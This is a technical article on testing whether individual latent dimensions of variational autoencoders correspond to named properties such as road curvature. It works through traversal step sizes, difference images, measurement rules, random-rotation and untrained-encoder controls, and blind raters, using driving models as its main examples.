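The actual variances are more useful than percentages of their total. *Exploring coupled tropical Pacific variability within a Multi-branch β-Variational Autoencoder* (2026) reports that each of its 20 dimensions accounts for 3% to 9% of the total variance and concludes that the encoder uses them all, but 20 equally inactive dimensions would each account for 5%.

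Another approach is to rank dimensions by how much they change the picture. In *Where and What?*, Zhu, Xu and Tao (2021) moved each dimension from −4 to 4 and added up the differences between neighbouring pictures, measured with an image-recognition network. They averaged the totals over many base codes and left out dimensions below a threshold. In a model of faces, however, a dimension that controlled colour saturation scored very low, because the recognition network responds more to content than to colour. A tester interested in a faint property should therefore keep dimensions near the threshold.

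A final check is to remove every dimension on the discard list at once. *Importance Weighted Autoencoders* (2015) evaluated all its models again without the inactive dimensions to confirm that those dimensions had not mattered.

### Choosing the step

A step of "two standard deviations" can mean three different distances, depending on whether the standard deviation is that of the posterior for this image, the dataset, or the target distribution. Many papers call the target distribution the prior, and its standard deviation is always 1. The table gives the distance moved in three made-up dimensions.

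| Dimension | Dataset spread | Posterior spread | Two posterior spreads | Two dataset spreads | Two prior units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | 1 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 2 | 2 |
| Weak | 0.3 | 0.95 | 1.9 | 0.6 | 2 |
| Inactive | 0.01 | 1 | 2 | 0.02 | 2 |

When steps are measured in posterior spreads, the informative dimension moves by a tenth of its normal variation between images, and the picture barely changes. The inactive dimension moves 20 times as far, but the picture doesn't change because the decoder doesn't use that dimension. A tester might conclude that both dimensions are useless.

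This unit also hides which informative dimensions matter most. As before, let c_j be the column of pixel changes for z_j, and s the noise that the model assumes in each pixel. For a roughly linear decoder, the earlier formula for posterior precision gives

|c_j|σ_j = s√(1 − σ_j²)

The left side is the size of the change in the whole picture (the square root of the summed squared pixel changes) when z_j moves by one posterior spread. It is 0.999s for a posterior spread of 0.05 and 0.98s for a posterior spread of 0.2. A step of one posterior spread therefore changes the picture by about the same small amount for every informative dimension. If the same two dimensions each move by one dataset spread instead, the changes are about 20s and 5s, and the first dimension clearly has more influence on the picture.

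Steps measured in posterior spreads test the narrower question of whether the decoder produces different reconstructions from codes to which the encoder assigns almost equal probability for one image. The automatic perturbation tool that Bairouk and colleagues built uses such steps, two posterior spreads up and two down.

For a strongly informative dimension, dataset spreads and prior units usually agree. Multiplying μ_j and σ_j by a constant c for every image, and having the decoder divide by c, leaves the reconstructions unchanged. If A is the dataset average of μ_j² + σ_j², the average penalty becomes

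½(c²A − 1 − ln c² − average of ln σ_j²)

This is smallest at c² = 1/A, so training adjusts the scale until A = 1. In Asperti's digit model, the variance of the means plus the average posterior variance is between 0.96 and 1.04 for all 16 dimensions. If the posterior variance is close to zero, the dataset spread must be close to 1.

The two units differ in size for weak dimensions, for models that have not finished training, and when another loss term sets the scale. *Towards Evaluating Robustness of Prompt Adherence in Text to Image Models* (2025) found that some dimensions had a spread far below 1, so it replaced the usual range of −3 to 3 with one running from 1.5 times the lowest value to 1.5 times the highest value in a batch of 128 images. Steps measured in dataset spreads adjust to such cases automatically, so they are the best default.

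Studies use very different ranges. Burgess and colleagues moved each dimension from −3 to 3, which covers 99.7% of a standard normal distribution. *dpVAEs* (2019) goes five standard deviations each way, which would exclude fewer than one normally distributed value in a million, and *Neighbor Embedding Variational Autoencoder* (2021) goes from −10 to 10. At such distances, the picture may show only how the decoder handles codes that never occurred in training. Schwarz and colleagues stayed between the lowest and highest values that their validation data produced.

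The tester should check where a step ends as well as how long it is. If the base image's z_j is already two dataset spreads above the average, adding two more puts it four above. One solution is to set z_j to fixed percentiles of its values across the dataset, such as the 5th, 25th, 75th and 95th.

Small steps are useful alongside large ones. *Evaluating Physical Consistency and Plausibility in Generative Scenario Models for Autonomous Driving* combines longer traversals with nudges of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 in each direction. The nudges measure how strongly the output responds near the starting point. The traversals show whether the response stays linear farther from it, which the paper tests by fitting curves of increasing complexity.

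### Reading a difference image

Subtracting the original image x instead of D(μ) brings in an error that has nothing to do with the perturbation:

D(μ + δe_j) − x = [D(μ + δe_j) − D(μ)] + [D(μ) − x]

The second bracket is the reconstruction error, which is the same for every dimension and every step. In the racing game, it would include the road tiles that the decoder fails to draw, so all 32 sliders would seem to remove them. The error can also reverse the apparent effect of a step. If a pixel has a brightness of 0.80 in the original, 0.60 in the reconstruction and 0.65 after the step, the step has lightened it by 0.05, but it seems to have darkened by 0.15 when compared with the original.

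The signs of the differences carry information about geometry. If a dark road on light grass shifts left, a band along its left edge darkens and a band along its right edge lightens. If the road widens, both bands darken. An image of absolute differences shows two bright bands in either case, so the tester could mistake a wider road for a shifted one.

All difference images should share one brightness scale. If the tester divides each image by its own largest value, as the tool by Bairouk and colleagues does, a dimension that changes pixels by at most 0.002 looks as strong as one that changes them by up to 0.4.

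It is also better to keep the upward and downward steps separate. Subtracting D(μ − δe_j) from D(μ + δe_j) roughly doubles the signal when the reconstruction changes linearly with z_j. But if the road bends left whichever way z_j moves, the two changes cancel and the dimension appears to do nothing.

### Why one base image misleads

Some properties are visible only when another property has the right value. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021) showed people curves made by adding a straight line to a sine wave, with one number for each property. When the wave's height was close to zero, changing its frequency barely changed the curve, and participants had trouble detecting it. Similarly, a dimension that sets the distance to the car in front has no car to move if the road is empty.

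The opposite mistake is to generalise from one clean result. Suppose changing a dimension only bends the road in 90% of images, but also changes its width in the other 10%. A test on one random base image will miss the width change 90% of the time. A test on ten will miss it 35% of the time, and it takes 29 images to bring the risk below 5%. The images should come from different drives because neighbouring video frames are nearly identical.

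Published figures often show less than this. *Enhancing Interpretability in Generative Modeling* (2025) starts from one galaxy image and shows the six most sensitive of ten dimensions. Schwarz and colleagues also show a single reference image for their flow, to save space. In *Discovering Influential Factors in Variational Autoencoders* (2018), each row of pictures starts from a different image, so a reader can see whether the effect holds across images.

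Most testers keep the other dimensions at the values the encoder gave the base image. Schwarz and colleagues did this because their flow is simple and has few distinct states. Setting the other dimensions to zero gives every test the same starting point, but a code of zeros is not typical. If 32 independent dimensions each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the dataset, a typical code lies about 5.7 (√32) from zero, so the image decoded from zero may be a blend that matches no real image.

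Averaging the difference images over many base images can hide a real effect. Roads lie in different places in different images, so the dark band from one image can cancel the light band from another. Counting the images that show the expected change avoids this problem.

### What blur conceals

A decoder trained on squared pixel error minimizes that error by drawing the average of all the images that fit the code. Suppose an image contains a white line one pixel wide, and the code narrows its position only to five neighbouring columns, all equally likely. The decoder then draws all five at a fifth of full brightness. If a perturbation shifts this range one column to the right, the leftmost column goes dark and the next column on the right rises to a fifth of full brightness. The difference image is only a fifth as strong as it would be if a sharp line had moved one column, so the tester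 may mistake it for noise.

Reconstruction errors affect small and distant things most, such as the far end of a bend, because an error of a few pixels can put them in the wrong place entirely. The dimension may therefore encode the curve even if the difference image is blank. Enlarging the step may reveal a faint change, but it cannot restore detail that the decoder never learned to reproduce.

### Names chosen after the fact

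Ross and colleagues tested how well people judge pictures made by changing a single dimension. In one part of the study, 90 people recruited online worked with three kinds of model, each with five dimensions. The first had one dimension for each true property, the second was an ordinary autoencoder that mixed the properties, and the third was a variational autoencoder that mixed them less.

Some participants saw pictures in which one dimension varied, then judged whether its value in a new picture was low, medium or high. Their reported confidence and their agreement that "the dial makes sense" were almost the same for all three models. In one version with the line-and-wave curves, people gave more correct answers for the mixed model (81%) than for the clean one (65%). Three people interviewed in a pilot study had matched pictures by eye and never worked out what the dimension did, which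 may explain this result.

Other participants had to turn one picture into another using sliders for all five dimensions. On simple white shapes, they completed 75% of the tasks with the clean model and 15% with the mixed one. On the curves, they completed 83% and 34%. People needed to know what a slider would do before they moved it, and a plausible name didn't help if it led them to expect the wrong result.

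A smaller study, on handwritten digits, recorded the names people gave to dimensions. Different participants called one dimension of a variational model "thickness", "0-1", "closedness" and "2-0". For a dimension of a model trained with digit labels, the names were much more consistent: "ccw" (counterclockwise), "LR Skew", "Rotation", "rotate" and "skew rotate cw/ccw". On average, only 20% of participants could label the dimensions of the ordinary autoencoder.

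A tester who looks at the reconstructed driving scenes before choosing a property has a lot of freedom in interpreting them. If the far road shifts left while the verge gets lighter, "curve", "sunlight" and "road surface" each fit part of the change. With 32 dimensions and ten familiar properties, there are 320 possible pairings. If one in a hundred looks convincing by chance, the tester will find about three such matches.

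The remedy is to write down a prediction before decoding anything. For z_7, the prediction might be that increasing its value bends the road to the left, while the road's width, the car's offset and the colour of the grass stay the same. A second viewer who has not heard the prediction can then describe the pictures.

### A driving model with one labelled dimension

In *Variational Autoencoder for End-to-End Control of Autonomous Driving* (2018), Amini, Schwarting and colleagues tried the manual test on footage from real roads. They drove a Toyota Prius around Boston for about four hours, used three hours for training and one for testing, and kept only footage in which the car held its lane. Their encoder compresses a colour frame of 66 by 200 pixels, or 39,600 numbers, into 25 dimensions. They also trained versions with 15, 50, 100 and 400 dimensions, and chose 25 by comparing errors on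 footage outside the training set.

Amini and colleagues trained one of the 25 dimensions, z_0, to match a label, the curvature of the car's path. They calculated curvature by dividing the car's yaw rate (how fast it turns, in radians per second) by its speed. For example, a car turning at 0.2 radians per second while travelling at 10 metres per second has a path curvature of 0.02 per metre, which is a circle with a radius of 50 metres. The model has no separate controller, so z_0 is also its steering command. The model's steering error was 4.4, compared with 3.8 for a similar network that only predicted steering.

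A car's path can differ slightly from the curve of the road. Amini and colleagues added frames from cameras mounted about two feet to the left and right of the central one, and altered the labels to teach the model to steer back to the middle. A straight road therefore has three different labels, depending on the camera. To match them, z_0 has to follow the car's sideways offset as well as the road's bend. Even if training were perfect, changing z_0 could shift the reconstructed road sideways as well as curve it.

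Amini and colleagues started from a code, moved one dimension in even steps and decoded the results. They show six dimensions, z_0 and five that had no labels. They recognised lane markings, surrounding vehicles and weather in the pictures from the unlabelled dimensions. Each row of pictures has a descriptive name, but they do not explain who chose the names or how. They also do not report the size of the steps, the number of base images they tried, or what happened when they moved the other 19 dimensions.

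Step size matters especially for z_0, because its label fixes its scale. In the plot of true against estimated steering, both axes run from about −0.1 to 0.1. If z_0 uses the same units, moving it by one prior unit would correspond to a turn with a radius of one metre, and the usual range of −3 to 3 would be 30 times too wide.

The name of z_0 comes from its label, so its pictures are evidence only about the decoder. The network learned the other five dimensions without labels for lane markings or vehicles, but the evidence for what they represent is weaker because someone named them by interpreting a few pictures. The snowy frames in the four hours of footage may come from only one or two drives, so a "weather" dimension might separate one route, or one day's light, from the rest.

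Amini and colleagues argue that training penalises redundant dimensions, so each should capture something distinct. But two dimensions can carry different information and still each mix the bend with the offset, as in a rotated code. Their uncertainty maps are another reason for caution, because the reconstructions were least certain around adjacent vehicles, on the distant horizon and where snow lay beside the road. They attribute this to the limited capacity of 25 dimensions. Vehicles and snow are among the things they identified in the unlabelled dimensions, and a distant curve would appear on the horizon.

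They also write that identifying the dimensions makes it possible to explain how the model determines its steering. The model's design rules this out for the five unlabelled dimensions, because the encoder calculates the steering command, z_0, directly from the image. If a tester encodes a frame and then changes the vehicle dimension, the decoder may draw a different car, but the steering command stays the same.

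## Measuring the change and comparing it with controls

To find out exactly how far the road moved, and whether its width also changed slightly, a tester needs measurements as well as the decoded pictures. The tester can define each property before decoding anything, measure it in every reconstruction by the same fixed rule, and record how the measurement changes with the dimension. Liu and colleagues followed this order in a simulated control task, giving each learned coordinate a physical meaning before examining what happened when they changed it.

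### A rule for road curvature

The racing game suits such a rule because it shows the track from above, so distances in the picture are proportional to distances on the ground. (Footage from a forward-facing camera needs an extra step that maps the road surface onto a flat plan.) For a reconstruction of 64 by 64 pixels, the rule could be:

1. Mark a pixel as road if its green value exceeds the average of its red and blue values by less than a fixed amount.
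2. In each of 21 rows, starting just ahead of the car, find the run of road pixels that connects to the road in the row below, and record the column x of its midpoint.
3. Fit the parabola x = a + by + cy² to the midpoints, where y is the distance ahead in pixels.
4. Calculate the curvature 10 pixels ahead as κ = −2c / (1 + (b + 20c)²)^(3/2). The minus sign makes left bends positive.
5. Return no reading if fewer than 15 rows contain road, or if the road runs off the side of the picture.

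Suppose the midpoints lie in columns 32, 31 and 28 at distances of 0, 10 and 20 pixels. The parabola through them has b = 0 and c = −0.01, so κ = 0.02 / 1.04^(3/2) = 0.019 per pixel, a left bend with a radius of about 53 pixels.

The same steps also measure possible side effects. Subtracting the car's column from the value of a gives the car's offset from the middle of the road. The length of the runs gives the road's width, and the average colour of the remaining pixels gives the brightness of the grass.

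### How the rule's own errors enter

If each midpoint is wrong by about half a pixel, the three-point calculation of 2c has an error of 0.5 × √6 / 100 = 0.012, more than half the curvature in the example. Fitting all 21 rows lowers the error to 0.0067 if the rows' errors are independent. A response is the difference between two readings, so its error is √2 times larger, but averaging over 100 base images reduces it to about 0.001.

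Averaging doesn't remove systematic errors. Subtracting the reading for the unperturbed reconstruction cancels a constant error, but if blur makes every bend look 20% gentler, every measured response will still be 20% too small.

Errors that make one property look like another are more serious. A horizontal run across a slanted road is longer than the road is wide. Where the road's midpoint moves half a column per row, the run is 12% too long (√1.25 = 1.118). A dimension that only bends the road would also seem to widen it, and the tester would wrongly conclude that it mixes two properties. Dividing each run by √(1 + slope²) corrects the error.

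To find such errors, the tester can run the rule on three kinds of picture before using it on any perturbed reconstruction:

- Original frames, whose true curvature the game can supply, show how accurate the rule is on sharp images.
- Unperturbed reconstructions of those frames show how much error the decoder's blur adds.
- Frames that the tester has shifted sideways by a few pixels show whether a change of offset alters the curvature reading.

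Counting the missing readings at every step also helps. If a large step pushes the sharpest bends out of the image, only gentler bends remain in the average, and the response will seem to level off.

### Direction, shape, size and side effects

For each base image, the tester subtracts the reading at D(μ) from the reading at D(μ + δe_j), then divides the difference by the property's standard deviation across the dataset so that curvature, width and brightness are on the same scale. The results go in a table with a row for each dimension and a column for each property. A dimension that carries only curvature has one large entry in its row, and if no other dimension carries curvature, that entry is also the only large one in its column.

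*Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) uses a table of this kind for a model that generates the movements of simulated road users and steers one aspect of their behaviour at a time, such as speed or safety. Because the generator draws random numbers, the paper compares each steered run with an unsteered run that starts from the same random seed. For the racing agent, using the encoder's means already removes the randomness.

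A table of effect sizes is more informative than a count of dimensions that have an effect, because the count depends on the cut-off. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) describes tests on 340 features of a network that plans a car's path. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's internal activity as many features, of which only a few are active at once. The experimenters raised one feature at a time by set multiples of its typical size and measured the planned path's curvature, sideways displacement and braking, among other quantities. Of the 340 features, 254 (about three-quarters) had a control score above 0.01, but only 68 (one-fifth) scored above 0.1.

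### Ten numbers for a highway manoeuvre

The most complete example from driving is *Evaluating Physical Consistency and Plausibility in Generative Scenario Models for Autonomous Driving*, by Mammen, Kayatas and Wagner. Their variational autoencoder uses recorded trajectories rather than images. Each trajectory lists the time, a nearby vehicle's sideways position and its forward speed at 100 moments. They trained the model on about 44,600 manoeuvres from 1,735 hours of driving on German highways. The six types of manoeuvre are moving into, out of or across the recording car's lane, each to the left or the right.

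The code has ten dimensions. Mammen and colleagues reserved one of them, z_0, for the type of manoeuvre, and they describe a loss term that pulls it towards a different value for each type. But their table of settings lists that term's weight as "not used", so it is unclear whether they used manoeuvre labels to train z_0.

They measured twelve quantities in each trajectory. They counted the manoeuvre as starting when the vehicle had completed 5% of its total sideways movement and ending at 95%, then fitted a constant acceleration before, during and after it. They read the starting speed and both lateral positions directly from the recording's end points, and calculated the final speed from the starting speed and the three fitted accelerations.

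Mammen and colleagues also tested this rule and found that its idealised curves fit the sideways movement moderately well (average R² of about 0.85) but fit speed poorly (about 0.21). A weak result for acceleration could therefore come from the definition of acceleration, from the code, or from both. If the total sideways movement is under 0.5 metres, the rule splits the time into equal thirds instead of using the 5% and 95% points. A tiny perturbation that moves a trajectory across that limit can therefore change the measured duration abruptly while the path hardly changes.

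For seven of the twelve quantities, the table below gives the R² of a linear formula that uses the whole code, of the best single dimension, and of the best single principal component of the raw trajectories.

| Quantity | Whole code | Best dimension | Best principal component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting lateral position | 0.95 | 0.76 (z_0) | 0.68 |
| Final lateral position | 0.96 | 0.64 (z_9) | 0.52 |
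| Starting speed | 0.94 | 0.76 (z_5) | 0.71 |
| Final speed | 0.95 | 0.74 (z_5) | 0.72 |
| Change in speed | 0.76 | 0.50 (z_4) | 0.77 |
| Acceleration during the manoeuvre | 0.54 | 0.33 (z_4) | 0.52 |
| Average sideways speed | 0.81 | 0.59 (z_0) | 0.65 |

The gap between 0.95 and 0.76 shows that z_0 doesn't hold all the information about starting position. Alone, z_9 predicts starting position with an R² of 0.12, and z_6 with an R² of 0.07. No single dimension predicts the duration of any phase with an R² above 0.06.

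These figures concern the encoder. To test the decoder, Mammen and colleagues started from the average code of the training set, z̄, and moved one dimension at a time:

z(α) = z̄ + α σ_k e_k, with α from −3 to 3

Here σ_k is the spread of dimension k across the dataset. They decoded each code, measured the twelve quantities, and calculated the correlation between α and each quantity. The largest correlations for individual dimensions were 0.87 for z_0 (with starting position), 0.87 for z_5 (with speed), 0.80 for z_9 (with final position) and 0.71 for z_4 (with the change in speed and the acceleration). None of the other six dimensions had a correlation above 0.39. The text refers to five dimensions with clear responses, but the table lists only these four. The number five may come from the nudge test described below, in which five dimension-quantity pairs passed the threshold.

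A correlation shows the direction of a response but little about its shape and nothing about its size. If α is evenly spaced from −3 to 3, a quantity proportional to α³ has a correlation of 0.92 with α. A quantity that is constant except for one jump in the middle has a correlation of 0.87, the same as z_0 and z_5. A jump is plausible for z_0 because the encoded manoeuvres form separate clusters along it, one for each type. The average code may lie between clusters, where there are few real manoeuvres.

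To find the shape, they fitted polynomials to the response:

Δp(δ) ≈ c_1δ + c_2δ² + … + c_Dδ^D

The stated method limits the polynomial degree D to 3 and selects the simplest fit with an R² above 0.95. But the results list degree-four polynomials for all five pairings, with R² values from 0.34 to 0.77, which contradicts the method on both counts. The low values probably come from pooling different manoeuvres, since a deterministic decoder gives one definite response from each starting code. When each type of manoeuvre is fitted separately, the polynomials need only degrees one to three. For example, final position responds linearly when a vehicle leaves the lane to the left, but follows a cubic curve when it crosses the lane. An engineer who calibrates z_9 on one type of manoeuvre therefore can't assume that the same setting works for another.

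For the nudge test, which uses small fixed steps, they divided the change in each quantity by its standard deviation across the data and counted anything above 0.1 as practically significant. At a nudge of 0.2, z_5 changed both speeds by 0.16 standard deviations, z_4 changed the speed difference by 0.14 and the acceleration by 0.12, and z_9 changed the final position by 0.11. The results table leaves out z_0.

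Changing z_9 had comparatively large side effects: the starting position, the average sideways speed and both forward speeds each changed by 0.04, more than a third of the main effect. None of these changes passes the threshold at this step size. But if responses grew in proportion to the step, a step of 0.5 would bring all four to the threshold, and a step of 0.1 would leave no significant effects for any dimension in the table.

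Mammen and colleagues also checked whether a real vehicle could drive the generated trajectories, using limits on tyre friction, sideways acceleration and sideways jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes). For five of the six manoeuvre types, the share of trajectories within these limits was within about five percentage points of the share in the training data. For vehicles crossing the lane to the left, the share was 74.5%, compared with 84.3% in the training data. Checking positions and speeds can therefore miss errors in a property left out of the response table.

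### Maps of where the picture changes

A tester with no list of properties can still measure which parts of the output respond when a dimension changes. Lang and colleagues call their method feature variance heterogeneity via latent traversal (FVH-LT). A feature here is one number in the output, such as a pixel value. For each input image, they draw a code from the encoder's distribution, move one dimension through L evenly spaced values while holding the others fixed, and decode each version. They calculate each pixel's variance across the L decoded images, then average over the input images. This gives one variance for each dimension and pixel, which they display as heatmaps.

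The method is closely related to the rates of change in the decoder's matrix J. If a dimension moves from a below to a above its starting value, then for pixel j and dimension k

variance ≈ J_jk² × a²L(L + 1) / (3(L − 1)²)

With many steps, the second factor approaches a²/3. If z_k ranges from −3 to 3, a pixel that brightens by 0.2 for each unit of z_k would have a variance of 0.04 × 3 = 0.12.

When the outputs already have names, the table can show which property a dimension changes. In a dataset of wine measurements, Lang and colleagues found a dimension that mainly changed the chloride content. For images, a heatmap shows where the picture changes but not what changes. Because variance has no sign, a heatmap, like an image of absolute differences, can't distinguish a road that shifts from one that widens. In tests on face photographs, Lang and colleagues still had to look at the decoded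 pictures to name dimensions such as hair and head orientation.

They also condense the table into an index from 0 to 1, which is higher when different dimensions change different outputs. Their model scored 0.89 and 0.91 on two simulated tables of numbers, but only 0.12 on faces and 0.18 on handwritten digits. A low score on images doesn't prove that the dimensions mix properties, since separate dimensions for curvature and offset would still change many of the same pixels. The tester can avoid this problem by keeping the traversal but calculating the variance of measured properties instead of pixels.

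### Random directions

Even a large response needs a comparison, because in a code where every dimension mixes the same few properties, any change will bend the road somewhat. The most direct control is to move the code the same distance in a random direction.

The concern behind this control goes back to *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013). Researchers often interpreted a unit, a single number inside an image classifier, by finding the images that gave it the highest values. Szegedy and colleagues did the same for random weighted combinations of units. In networks trained on handwritten digits and on photographs, the images for a random combination seemed to have as much in common as those for a single unit. They concluded that single units have no special role in representing meaning.

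However, they judged this by eye from short rows of images. Later researchers used a fixed procedure to score how well units match concepts, as *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) does for objects such as trees. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) cites a finding that single units match meaningful concepts more closely than random directions do. A row of similar-looking images is therefore weak evidence for either side.

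For a fair comparison, the tester should first exclude the inactive dimensions and scale each remaining one to have a spread of 1 across the dataset. If only 12 of the 32 dimensions are active, a random direction through all 32 has on average 62.5% of its squared length in dimensions that don't affect the decoder's output, which makes it too weak a control.

Suppose the 12 active dimensions change the curvature by r_1 to r_12 per unit, and the decoder is roughly linear. The share of the response that belongs to z_7 is

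r_7² / (r_1² + … + r_12²)

If the code had a random orientation, z_7's share of the response would average 1/12, or 8%, and would exceed 31% only 5% of the time. So z_7 can have a larger share than 95% of random directions even if more than two-thirds of the response is in the other dimensions.

A tester who picks the best dimension after seeing the results needs a stricter comparison. In a randomly oriented code, the largest of the 12 shares exceeds 31% about half the time. A better control is to rotate all 12 dimensions together at random, record the largest share among the new axes, and repeat 1,000 times. For one property, the largest share exceeds 54% in about 5% of the rotations, so the best dimension's share should be above 54%.

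Mammen and colleagues' tables allow a rough version of this comparison for the encoder. The ten single-dimension R² values for starting speed add up to 0.92, and z_5 accounts for 0.76 of that, or 83%. If the dimensions are uncorrelated, randomly rotating a ten-number code gives one dimension more than 60% of the total only about 5% of the time. By this measure z_5 lines up with speed far better than chance, although it doesn't separate starting speed from final speed.

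### Principal components and untrained encoders

Comparing a code with principal components shows whether its match with a property required a neural network. In the highway data, a single principal component predicts the change in speed slightly better than a linear formula using all ten dimensions of the code. Mammen and colleagues explain that the change in speed is a simple sum and difference of the recorded values, which suits a linear method. For starting lateral position, the code does better by 0.09. In the racing game, the tester would compute 32 principal components of the frames, move along each one by its own spread in the dataset, and apply the same curvature rule. If moving along a component bends the road as cleanly as moving along z_7 does, z_7 still matches the curve, but the match may reflect only how the pixels vary.

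Mammen and colleagues also replaced the codes with random numbers and found R² values between −0.016 and 0, which shows that their fitting procedure does not produce spurious relationships. But the random numbers contained no information about the manoeuvres, so almost any compression of the data would give a higher R².

An untrained encoder, which has the same layers as the trained one but random weights, is a harder control to beat. It keeps much of the information in an image because it mixes the pixel values without erasing them all. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) reports how well image networks predict activity in a part of the brain that responds to objects. The average correlation was 0.355 for trained networks and 0.162, nearly half as much, for untrained ones.

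Trained encoders can lose their advantage over untrained ones on simple drawn images. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) tested whether a formula for object positions carried over from one drawing style to another. Most trained encoders clearly beat their untrained versions. But CLIP, a widely used image encoder, scored 0.34 with its trained weights and 0.31 with random ones, and the encoder ResNet-50 did better untrained. Frames from the racing game are also simple drawings, so a random encoder might succeed on them too.

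The gap between trained and untrained encoders also depends on how much fitting the tester allows. *What Makes a Latent Space Shared?* (2026) fitted a map between codes for matching recordings of human motion and counted how often the map found the right counterpart. With 256 training pairs, it succeeded 67% of the time for trained encoders and 7% for untrained ones. With 20,942 pairs, the figures were 96% and 74%. Testing a single dimension involves very little fitting, so a high score is harder to reach with random weights.

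For the decoding question, the tester has to freeze the untrained encoder and train a new decoder on its codes. The decoder may fail to draw a track, as happened with the first-generation encoder in *Deep Neuroevolution of Recurrent and Discrete World Models*. The tester then has no track to measure and can use the control only for the encoding question.

Another option is to keep the trained network and break the link between images and measurements, for example by shuffling the curvature values among the frames. *Task-guided cross-subject latent alignment* (2026) shows why such a control needs a score as well as a plot. It trained an autoencoder with a 32-number code on brain scans and on an image network's responses to the pictures people had viewed. After the pairing was shuffled, a plot of the code still showed eight neat clusters, but these corresponded to the eight people and not to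 what they had seen. The score for grouping by category fell from 0.34 with the correct pairing to 0.018 after shuffling.

### Retraining with new seeds

Mammen and colleagues list a single random seed, 42, so we can't tell from their results how much the matches vary between runs. Their tests of other code lengths suggest that the variation could be large. The best single dimension predicted the change in speed with an R² of 0.69 with six numbers in the code, 0.50 with ten and 0.33 with twelve. Without repeated runs at each length, some of this difference could be due to chance.

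Lang and colleagues trained each model ten times (five for faces) and matched the dimensions across runs before averaging the variance tables. They used the KL penalty to separate informative from inactive dimensions and took the run with the most informative dimensions as the reference. They then correlated the variance profiles of the reference with those of another run, paired the two dimensions with the most similar profiles, removed them, and repeated this until no remaining pair exceeded a set correlation. They paired the leftover dimensions at random.

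Because this method looks for similar dimensions, some agreement between runs is guaranteed. The random pairing can also average a dimension for the curve in one run with a dimension for grass in another. The tester should therefore report how many runs contained a real match. This is simpler with a curvature rule, because the tester can check in each run whether any dimension passes the random-rotation control. Passing in nine runs out of ten supports a claim about the training method, but if only two runs pass, the claim should be limited to those two networks. Reporting individual runs is more useful than reporting only an average. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) plots every seed separately and gives each error as a percentage of the error from shuffled data, so 100% means no better than shuffled.

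### Blind raters

Human viewers can catch failures that a fixed rule misses, such as a second road appearing in the grass. They should not know which dimension they are looking at or what the tester expects. In one design, a viewer sees two reconstructions of the same scene in random order, one from an upward step and one from a downward step, and says which road bends further left. Some pairs come from random directions and some are identical, which helps identify viewers who see differences that aren't there.

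Someone who guesses will get 50% of pairs right on average, and will get 26 or more out of 40 right only 4% of the time. If viewers do well but the curvature rule finds no response, the rule probably needs repair. If the rule finds a response that viewers can't see, the change may be real but small, or the rule may be measuring something else, such as a lighter verge that it classifies as road.

### Many dimensions, many properties

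If none of the 320 pairings of 32 dimensions with ten properties were real, a 5% significance test would still pass about 16 of them. The Holm correction sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/320, the next with 0.05/319 and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. This keeps the chance of even one false match to at most 5%. *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense* (2026) applies the correction to comparisons between 20 pairs of trained and untrained networks.

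If p-values come from shuffling, the correction requires many shuffles. With 1,000 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/1,001, or about 0.001, but the first comparison requires a p-value of about 0.00016 or less. The tester would need at least 6,399 shuffles for any result to pass.

For a decoder, the choice of null hypothesis matters as much as the correction. Changing an active dimension nearly always alters every measured property slightly, so with enough base images even a negligible side effect becomes statistically significant. Comparing shares of the response with those from random rotations avoids this problem, because it tests whether the response is more concentrated in one dimension than a random orientation would make it. To cover the whole table, the tester records the largest share for any property in each rotation. With 12 active dimensions and ten unrelated properties,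 the best pairing needs a share of about 69% to beat 95% of the rotations. The threshold falls to 54% if the tester named the property in advance, and to 31% if the tester also named the dimension.

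## Changing the scene and reading the code

Someone who moves a slider runs the encoder only once, to get the code of the base image. Every later picture comes from the decoder alone, so the pictures can't show whether z_7 changes when a bend appears in front of the camera. To find out, the tester has to change the bend in the scene, encode the new image, and see which numbers in the code change.

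Because training pushes the decoder to undo the encoder, one test might seem to make the other unnecessary. But even an encoder and decoder that invert each other perfectly can give different answers. Suppose curvature and offset are in units of their dataset spread, and the encoder calculates

z_7 = curvature

z_12 = offset + 0.5 × curvature

The decoder must then recover the two properties as

curvature = z_7

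offset = z_12 − 0.5 × z_7

Raising the curvature in the scene by 1 raises z_7 by 1 and z_12 by 0.5, while moving the car changes only z_12. So z_7 responds only to curvature, and z_12 responds to both properties. When the sliders change the code instead, raising z_7 by 1 bends the road and shifts it by half a unit, but raising z_12 only shifts it. For a linear code, the scene test measures the encoder's matrix of rates of change, and the code test measures the inverse of that matrix. Both tests show a one-to-one match only if every row and column of the matrix has a single nonzero entry.

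### Pairs of scenes that differ in one property

The racing game suits the scene test because its program draws the track from coordinates, which a tester can edit. For each base scene, the tester renders one frame, changes a single property, and renders a second frame. The tester then subtracts the encoder's means for the two frames and divides the difference in each dimension by that dimension's spread across the dataset. Repeating this with several sizes of change on many base scenes shows whether each dimension responds consistently.

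Only the bend ahead changes between versions of the scene, and all colours stay fixed. The car is in the middle of a road 10 pixels wide, pointing up the picture, with 48 pixels of view in front of it. The first 8 pixels of road are straight in every version, which keeps the car's position and heading relative to the road the same. Beyond them, the road either stays straight or bends left with a curvature of 0.005, 0.01 or 0.02 per pixel. At the top of the picture, the three bends put the road about 4, 8 and 20 pixels to the left of the straight road.

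Even in these frames, bending the road also increases its visible area. The sharpest bend adds about 6 pixels to the length of road in view, so about 64 of the picture's 4,096 pixels change from grass to road. Widening the straight road by 1.3 pixels adds the same area without a bend. If z_7 doesn't change when the road widens, the extra area doesn't explain its response to the bend.

The tester should then change the other properties in the same way. The table shows invented results for two dimensions, in dataset spreads.

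| Change to the scene | Far end of the road moves left by | z_7 | z_12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature rises from 0 to 0.02 | 20 pixels | 1.6 | 0.1 |
| Car turns 10 degrees to the right | 8.5 pixels | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Car moves 3 pixels to the right | 3 pixels | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| Grass becomes 10% darker | 0 pixels | 0.0 | 0.0 |

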